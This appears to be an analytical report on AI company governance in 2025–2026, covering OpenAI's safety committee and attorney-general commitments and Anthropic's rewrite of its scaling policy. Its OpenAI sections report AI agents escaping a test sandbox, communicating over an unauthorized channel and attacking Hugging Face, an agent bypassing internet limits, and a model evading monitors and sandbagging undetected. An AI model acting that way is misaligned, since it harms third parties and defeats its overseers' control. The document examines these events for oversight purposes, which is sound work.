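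The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have objected to OpenAI's recapitalization. OpenAI had originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that idea after "engagement and prompting" from both offices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware reviewed the recapitalization for just over a year. She and Rob Bonta of California then agreed not to object in return for commitments, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

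### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Delaware's list of commitments and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) largely agree on the committee:

- **Position.** The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board and will not move to the company.
- **Power over releases.** It can require safeguards, and can go as far as halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
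- **Chair.** The chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on safety and security.
- **Duty of the company's directors.** On safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the shareholders' financial interests.

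California also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The state requires the Foundation to notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

These terms make clear that the committee can halt a release without the full board, a point that OpenAI's September 2024 announcement had left open. The approval right goes further than anything in the April 2025 framework, which only lets the committee review management's decisions. OpenAI would need the committee's consent and could no longer proceed if the committee said nothing. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", which suggests that the committee was already approving some decisions before the recapitalization.

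It is unclear which decisions the right covers. OpenAI has not published the contract, although it had to give the California attorney general a copy. The memorandum refers to the company's safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. The Preparedness Framework fits that description, so a new version might well need the committee's approval. But the contract could define the right more narrowly, for example as approval of individual releases.

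It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run. The strongest measure that either attorney general named was halting a release. The committee's oversight extends to development, and "mitigation measures" could include halting training, but neither document makes this explicit. The gap became important in 2026, when OpenAI's most serious known incident involved models it had not released.

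OpenAI would now find it harder to weaken the committee because the committee's powers no longer rest on the board's decision alone. Its authority to halt releases is part of an agreement with the attorney general that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court would decide disputes about it. The attorney general has no explicit veto over changes, but OpenAI promised that the committee would keep this authority, so removing it would probably break the agreement.

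Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

At the recapitalization, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's main power over the company is to appoint and remove the company's directors, so all but one of the people who would have to dismiss a failing company board were members of that board. Three of the committee's four members were also company directors.

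The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions reduces this conflict, since a director has the same duty in both roles. The rule also expressly covers everything the committee's members do and decide in that role. But someone first has to recognize a decision as a safety question. A director who has just discussed revenue might see the choice of whether to give testers two more weeks as a scheduling matter. OpenAI promised annual training on these duties for directors who serve on both boards. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide it.

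Both attorneys general also required a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, within a year. For most of that year OpenAI did not appoint one:

| Date | Change | Foundation directors not on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Recapitalization | 1 (Kolter) |
| November 2025 | Larry Summers resigns | 1 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join both boards | 1 |
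| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board | 2 (Kolter and Christiano) |

Summers, a director since the settlement that brought Altman back in 2023, resigned after the release of his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein. He had not been on the SSC, so its membership did not change. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who are mostly lawyers, campaigned over the restructuring and now tracks OpenAI's compliance with the agreements. It pointed out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website, and warned of possible conflicts of interest (Not For Private Gain, 2026). A customer might want powerful models early, though it would also suffer if they were insecure.

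### What Kolter disclosed about the committee's interventions

Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published on 2 November 2025, a few days after the agreements, that they largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. By his account, the recapitalization gave the committee firmer legal backing and a new place in the structure but few new powers.

Kolter described a broad remit for the committee. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he said. His examples included AI agents that leak data after reading malicious text online, the security of model weights, AI help with developing bioweapons and carrying out cyberattacks, and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. He would not say whether the committee had ever intervened in a release.

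Kolter answered the question six months later, on 12 May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He added that on other occasions the committee's questions or requests for more data before its final review had led to delays. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript, is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings, and it partly answers Weissman. It suggests that the members do a final review before a model is released and that OpenAI waits for the outcome, which the company had not made clear in 2024.

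The quoted testimony does not specify which models were involved, what worried the committee, how long the delays lasted, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that management found easy to accept. Both formal requests concerned models, so they do not show whether the committee has ever contested the text of the framework.

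The committee's resources are another concern. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. The agreements oblige the company to give the Foundation the personnel and services it reasonably needs for free, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. But in September 2026 Calvin and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but it still had no chief executive.

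Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for AI safety research, so this does not prove he thinks the Foundation has no oversight role. Still, committee members with other jobs and no staff of their own have to rely on the company's employees both to present evidence and to analyse it.

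### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and served briefly as an Anthropic trustee.

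The committee probably now has five members:

| Member | Joined the committee | Main background | Role on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | Machine learning research | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI alignment research | Observer |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Military and cybersecurity | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Technology business | Director |
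| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Law, media business | Director |

D'Angelo's and Seligman's memberships are the least certain. OpenAI named both as members in September 2024. In November 2025, O'Brien counted four members but named only Kolter and Nakasone. There is no known announcement that D'Angelo or Seligman has left.

Christiano brought expertise the committee had lacked. Kolter studies attacks that make models break their rules, which is closely related to misuse. Christiano has spent much of his career studying models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, even when nobody is trying to misuse them. After he joined, two of the five members had the background to question OpenAI's technical evidence in detail, up from one of four.

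In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

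Christiano argued that AI systems might soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress so much that six months would bring more algorithmic improvement than almost all of the previous decade. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate the research fully within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He also argued that developers train their agents to earn as much reward as possible, which might teach the agents to evade human control and hide that they were doing so. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theoretical possibility.

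Some coverage made Christiano's statement sound more like an accusation against OpenAI than it was. The headline of Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* singled out the company, but Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular. He was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members and the company's leaders took the problem, and he wanted outsiders to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

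By that standard, his appointment is only a promising sign. But directors rarely begin by publicly declaring the company's risk too high. If the committee later approves a framework that does little about loss of control, outsiders can cite his statement and ask him why he considered the framework adequate. The OpenAI Foundation welcomed his independence, saying its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

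### His government post and the second Foundation-only seat

Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and evaluates advanced models. In a footnote to its announcement, the Foundation said that in his CAISI role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

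The recusal therefore restricts his government work and leaves him free to vote on the SSC. It prevents him from testing OpenAI's models for the government while overseeing them for the company, and from using access to competitors' models in a way that could benefit OpenAI. It also means that CAISI can no longer use one of its most experienced people for evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The footnote does not cover committee discussions of a disagreement between OpenAI and CAISI. It would seem sensible for him to step aside from those, but the Foundation announced no such rule.

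Christiano's seat appears to satisfy Delaware's requirement that at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the company's board. An observer on that board has no vote and is not a director, so the Foundation met this condition about seven weeks before the deadline.

California's wording leaves a little more doubt. Its memorandum requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office in October 2025, a newcomer would not count, and one of the existing directors had to give up a seat on the company's board. This matters because appointing a newcomer leaves everyone who serves on both boards in place. But the looser reading, which allows a newcomer, seems more natural, and Not For Private Gain had also called on OpenAI simply to name another Foundation-only director. The Foundation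 said that the appointment built on its commitments to the attorneys general, but did not claim that it fulfilled this one. Neither attorney general is known to have commented on the point.

### The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents had been communicating through a channel OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 took part in the attack. About a week later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI realized that its models were responsible.

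Some employees had seen warning signs much earlier. In May, one team noticed that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but nobody understood the significance. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity with the hacking test and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

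It is not known whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation, one of the few roles it has publicly given the committee in 2026. The incident showed that the power to halt releases helps little when an unreleased model causes harm during testing. The directors might have learned of the May observations from the monthly reports that OpenAI dropped from the framework in 2025, but only if staff had thought the observations worth including.

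OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the slowdown that followed. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also required stricter isolation for risky work and expanded its automated monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, staff are supposed to pause the activity.

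These measures were expensive and make it harder to argue that OpenAI never puts safety ahead of speed. But the company did not mention the committee in the post, so management may have ordered the pauses, or the committee may have insisted on them. Kolter testified in May, too early for his testimony to show which.

In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got past its restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In early November, OpenAI's website listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models but did not list GPT-6.1 Astra, which is consistent with that report.

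OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee took part in the decision to shelve the release. The committee could use its power in a case like this, and the decision was the first known one of its kind after Christiano's arrival. But OpenAI found the failure in its own tests, and management could have cancelled the launch without pressure from directors.

### Astra, the first model at the Critical threshold

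On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and a White House official confirmed that the company had voluntarily informed the administration.

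OpenAI made the designation official on 1 September in a post titled *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests against a well-protected browser and operating system, Astra had found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also said in the post that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it would release the model soon. It released Astra two days later, at first restricting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

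Because of the order of these steps, OpenAI's April 2025 framework never clearly required a complete halt to Astra's development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Throughout August, OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical, so it slowed some work and continued other work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had held back, which was for future versions of Astra. By the time it formally called Astra Critical, it already considered the safeguards sufficient.

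This may have been reasonable, since OpenAI needed time to test the model and took precautions meanwhile. But management's choice of when to make the finding also influenced when the strictest rule would apply. An independent committee could have asked OpenAI to treat Astra as Critical from 7 August. Nothing public shows whether the SSC considered this.

The evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI built decoy tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra tried it in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

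However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly in evaluations, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

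OpenAI emphasized that these results came mainly from tests in which it told the model to hide. This matters because a model that can deceive its monitors may have no inclination to do so. But the good alignment results are less reassuring if the model might be able to behave differently when it recognizes a test. Whoever approved the release had to decide whether better measured behaviour outweighed a weaker ability to detect bad behaviour. Christiano, whose expertise centres on questions like this, joined the committee six days after the launch.

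OpenAI did not mention the SSC in its posts of 1 and 3 September, so readers could not tell from them whether the committee approved Astra's launch, set conditions or disagreed. In 2024, OpenAI had listed the committee's review among the safety measures for o1-preview, a much less dangerous model. The committee probably reviewed Astra, since Kolter has described a final review before releases. If its contractual approval right covers releases, OpenAI also needed its consent.

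### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced in its 18 August post that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together and reflect what future models can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way and said that most of the document dated from 2023, which understates how much of it OpenAI changed in April 2025.

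The framework's text was out of date. Not For Private Gain found that it did not reflect the split between the Foundation and the company, or the committee's power to stop a release. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, and by September 2026 the current version was 17 months old. OpenAI may still have followed this rule, since it could have reviewed the text without changing it.

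The lack of a standard for Critical models was a more serious problem. OpenAI had expected to add one before any model reached that level, but it classified Astra as Critical and released it without adding one. The company described its safeguards in detail, but it chose them while preparing Astra for launch. Not For Private Gain called them "improvised at the moment of need". Without a standard written in advance, the committee had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate while OpenAI was still deciding what the requirements should be.

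Not For Private Gain also accused OpenAI of retreating from its commitments through the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it considered a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the newer document largely covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, while the older one also covers internal use. The accusation goes too far as long as both documents remain in force, because the newer one does not cancel the Preparedness Framework's commitments. But OpenAI risks penalties under California law only for violating the newer document, so using it as the model for the rewrite would matter a great deal.

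OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by late November 2026. The posts listed on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and an article on detecting misaligned models, but no new framework. On 16 November OpenAI introduced embedded assessors from four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If the committee's members receive the findings directly, they could have an account of OpenAI's safety work that does not come from management.

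OpenAI has not announced who is reviewing the draft. Under the existing procedure, the chief executive would decide on it, subject to the committee's oversight. The approval right agreed with California may also give the committee a veto. Its members have had more than three months' notice, from the August announcement to late November, compared with about nine weeks before the last revision. Until OpenAI publishes the new version, its safeguards for Critical models remain in blog posts and system cards, which it can change without following the amendment procedure.

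## Anthropic's new trustees and the policy rewrite of early 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy half a year before OpenAI announced that it would do the same. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the company's commitment to stop training and deploying models whenever its safeguards were inadequate. On 21 January, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had announced the departure of two of its three remaining founding members. Given the timing, one might suspect that their departure made the commitment easier to drop.

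### Trustees and directors in office

On 21 January Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the Trust and that Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had "concluded their terms". It gave no other reason for their departure. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, and a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. He had also co-led a California working group on frontier AI models. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, said it needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations.

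Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February, eleven days before the new policy took effect. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) highlighted his part in taking General Motors public, which was useful experience for a company that would prepare its own public offering later that year. The biography Anthropic (2026) published describes his technology work in government as modernizing federal systems and does not mention AI safety.

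| Person | Body | In office for version 2.2 (14 May 2025) | After the announcement of 21 January 2026 | 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trust (chair) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kanika Bahl | Trust | Yes | No | No |
| Zach Robinson | Trust | Yes | No | No |
| Richard Fontaine | Trust | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trust | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
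| Daniela Amodei | Board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yasmin Razavi | Board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jay Kreps | Board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reed Hastings | Board | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chris Liddell | Board | No | No | Yes |

The Trust went from four members to three, leaving two of its five seats empty. Only Shah had been a trustee during any earlier revision of the policy. By contrast, four of the board's six directors had been in office for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2.

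Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell. When a seventh director joined in April, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust "now" made up a majority, which means at least four of the seven. Kreps, Hastings and the new director account for three. The fourth was probably Liddell, although it could have been Daniela Amodei if the Trust controlled her seat, as Stein-Perlman believed. Either way, Trust appointees seem to have held three of the six seats in February, one short of a majority.

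### The end of the commitment to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. As GovAI explained, the company had promised to pause, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

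In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic moved most of the demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit" to following alone.

Automated AI research is a good example. Version 2.1 would have required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. For a similar threshold in version 3.0, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, centralized monitoring of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment and better internal attempts to break its own safeguards. It only recommends that the industry protect against the strongest plausible attackers and that developers be able to stop their own chief executives from misusing their models.

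Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
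- **All relevant competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every other developer with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay its work until it does.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

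These conditions do not cover the situation that most worries critics, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. They also require Anthropic to know a lot about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting at Anthropic, wrote in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that the benefits and drawbacks of this part of the policy were both "pretty low" and that it mainly signalled intentions. He thought it could still discourage a race to the bottom if all the relevant companies took a similar approach.

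Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it wanted, and said so more clearly in version 3.1 in April. But a director or trustee who opposed a launch could have cited the duty to pause in the old text, while under the new one they would usually have to persuade management that a pause was a good idea.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced some of the pressure from its old policy with two kinds of public document. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic shares it with its employees, the board and the Trust, and publishes a redacted version. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

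The first Roadmap included a plan to build methods for attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that would outperform the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. By 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had completed two easier goals, one of which was to launch its "moonshot" security research projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects, which should make the next round of grading more informative.

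A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models, as well as internal ones that pose significant additional risks. For each kind of threat, the company must estimate the risk that remains despite its safeguards. It must also report any departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. Version 3.0 is more demanding than its predecessors in this respect, because Anthropic may have to admit that its models are dangerous even if it has met every formal requirement.

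Karnofsky accepted that nothing in the text requires these reports to be good. He expected outsiders to compare companies' reports and put pressure on the companies with weaker ones. This could work if other developers publish comparable reports, but each company would be writing about itself.

External reviewers could help with that problem. Anthropic would give them a report with few or no redactions and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers could not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic would not restrict their criticism as long as they protected confidential information. But a review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important.

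According to Karnofsky, this threshold was probably later than ideal, partly because the drafters had not had time to refine it. He also worried about finding suitable reviewers, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and might donate to them. By February the company had completed only a partial pilot on one of its four kinds of threat, though an external review of the first full Risk Report was under way.

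### What the Trust gained and lost

Version 3.0 gave the trustees new powers, the most important being a veto over decisions in which marginal risk, the argument about competitors' models, plays a major role. Under version 2.0, the company only had to consult them before using a similar argument to lower its safeguards.

It isn't clear who decides whether the argument plays a "major" role. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) interprets the policy's terms, so management may decide whether the trustees get a vote. Anthropic also appears able to avoid the trustees' veto by justifying a risky model mainly by its benefits, without relying much on what competitors were doing. It would then need only the approval of the chief executive and the RSO.

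The Trust also gained a minor power to decide on its own that a Risk Report is significantly redacted, even if management and the board disagree. For a highly capable model, that decision would trigger an external review. Anthropic also had to consult the Trust when choosing the reviewers, and two months later it changed the rule to require the Trust's approval.

But the trustees appear to have lost a chance to comment before a launch. Version 2.0 entitled them to see the supporting report before Anthropic went ahead with a model. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the RSO share a Risk Report with them "promptly" after approving it, and Anthropic does not publish one with each new model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy does not require it to show the trustees that analysis first.

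Anthropic may brief the trustees anyway, and it added a requirement for regular briefings in version 3.2. But the February text gave the trustees a veto in a rare situation and less advance notice in ordinary ones. A trustee who read it closely would have had good reason to raise this, though there is no public sign of whether anyone did.

### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic attributed the change to a combination of three problems. The first was scientific uncertainty. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported produced ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

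The second problem was that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models crossed dangerous thresholds. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It also said that it could have kept the old structure by making the higher safety levels easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point in its favour, because outsiders would have found it much harder to notice if the company had quietly weakened standards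 it had not yet written.

Jared Kaplan, the RSO, made the same argument about competitors to Time. According to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which summarizes the Time article, he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky put more emphasis on the old policy's effect inside the company. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion could have forced a long pause. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove it before it did. Leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years.

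The best argument for the rewrite is probably that a rule that punishes a company for finding danger gives its staff a reason not to find it. This problem was already becoming practical. On 10 February, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold for AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have required a pause, but crossing the next one might have.

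The same pressure could have been a reason to give the judgement to independent reviewers or trustees with access to the test results, who would have less to lose from an inconvenient finding. Anthropic moved some way in this direction with external review, but it left the final assessment with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and at the same time weakened the consequences of the finding.

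Version 2.2 had narrowed the protection against theft by employees, eight days before the first model needed it. Karnofsky wrote in his essay that some colleagues had understood the security standard as a promise to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. His account supports the suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the requirement at least partly because it could not meet it.

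### The dispute over the dropped commitment

Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had abandoned a promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West similarly said Anthropic had pledged to stop building if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it.

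Karnofsky replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had openly included an escape clause in case competitors were less careful. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and said that a large voluntary pause was never one of their main goals. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. But the policy's first sentence called it a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. Readers who took it that way understood it correctly, though they may have trusted it too much.

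He also wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would actually pause for long on its own because of such a policy. If other insiders agreed, the directors who approved the earlier versions and the trustees the company consulted were considering a commitment that some of the people responsible for it never expected to keep. Whether the directors and trustees knew this matters a lot in judging their oversight.

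Other objections concerned the message to competitors and governments. Anthropic was the first company to openly give up such an ambitious promise, so others might feel free to do the same. Karnofsky answered that some competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than an example to follow, and that regulators could correctly conclude that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation. A commenter on his essay had expected the broken commitments and was more troubled by what they saw as Anthropic's leaders shirking responsibility for the lack of regulation.

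Anthropic could have waited until it needed to invoke its exit, in case the stricter safeguards turned out to be achievable. Karnofsky did not think waiting would have been obviously wrong. But he feared that a last-minute change would teach other developers to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, and he thought the old requirements were distorting the company's work every day. Changing a rule well before it applies is easier to defend than changing it a week before. The early change also meant that Anthropic never had to tell the public it was setting the rule aside for a specific model.

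### How Anthropic adopted version 3.0

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change in February. He called the process "very long and effortful". People who saw previews of the new policy gave him private feedback, much of it about how different audiences would interpret the announcement. People, mainly within the company, also debated whether the Roadmap would motivate staff as strongly as the threat of a pause.

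He did not name the people who saw the previews. Neither his essay nor Anthropic's announcement mentions the Trust's role in the process or the board's vote. The company probably obtained the board's approval and consulted the Trust, since ignoring its own procedure for such a prominent change would have been reckless. But it has not published the date of the vote, the result, or the trustees' advice.

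The changelog entry for version 3.0 is also unusually brief. It calls the document a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. For version 2.2, which changed one footnote, Anthropic wrote a paragraph of explanation and published a marked-up comparison with the previous text. Its log of versions lists no such comparison for version 3.0. A marked-up comparison might have been hard to read after a complete rewrite, but a table of dropped commitments would have been readable and would have shown that the trustees had lost their advance notice.

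Semafor attributed a remark about "tying [ourselves] to the mast" to an unnamed board member. If the attribution is correct, this is the only known public comment on the new policy by a director outside management. However, Karnofsky, who was not a director, used nearly the same phrase in his essay, so Semafor may have misdescribed him as a board member.

Liddell's arrival probably made little difference to the vote. Before he joined, Dario and Daniela Amodei needed one of the other three directors to form a majority. After he joined, they still needed only one of the other four (Liddell, Razavi, Kreps or Hastings), because a three-three tie would have gone to Dario as chief executive, if loops reads the certificate of incorporation correctly. Liddell had also been a director for less than two weeks when the policy took effect, although he may have seen a draft before his appointment.

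### Whether the turnover made the rewrite easier

The timing suggests that Anthropic did not need new trustees to change its policy. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about eleven months when Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, and Bahl and Robinson appear to have been trustees for most of that time. The plan therefore began under the earlier trustees, and Cuéllar, who joined five weeks before the rewrite was finished, can't have had much influence on its basic direction.

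It is less certain that the departing trustees had any influence on the rewrite. Karnofsky gave a date for the start of his campaign but not for the first full draft, and Anthropic may have sent the Trust a text only at the end. Anthropic could have consulted the Trust before or after the two left. Their departure dates are also uncertain, because trustees serve one-year terms and both joined in September 2023, so January is an odd time for a term to end. They may have stayed until the Trust found a successor, or left some time before the announcement.

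In their parting statements, Bahl praised Anthropic's leaders for taking safety seriously, and Robinson said the leaders' commitment to it had endured as the company grew. Neither mentioned the policy. Nothing in the statements suggests that they resigned in protest or were forced out, but people rarely criticize a company in its own press release. No current or former trustee is known to have spoken publicly about version 3.0.

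Cuéllar, the new trustee, had worked on the regulation of frontier models in California and served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research, so he was not an obvious choice for anyone who wanted less scrutiny. He was probably better prepared than Bahl or Robinson to ask what would replace the commitment to pause. He also had another demanding job at the time, and he later moved from the Trust into the company.

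The Trust had a right to be consulted on the rewrite but could not block it by voting against it, so Anthropic did not need friendlier trustees to get the policy through. The trustees could have resisted indirectly, because Anthropic had given the Trust the power to remove the directors it elected. Removing directors over a policy dispute would have been extraordinary, and there is no indication that anyone considered it.

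The departures of Bahl and Robinson may have weakened the Trust's review of the new policy. Both had been trustees for all three earlier revisions, and might have remembered what Anthropic told the Trust in 2024 about its exit clause or in 2025 about employees stealing models. After they left, Shah was the only trustee who could compare the new explanations with the old ones from experience. Fontaine had served for about eight months. Anthropic could have reduced the loss of experience by keeping the two trustees until the policy took effect, but it did not. It could also have asked them to comment on the draft, but it has not said whether it did.

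## Anthropic's Trust and board before its stock market flotation, March to December 2026

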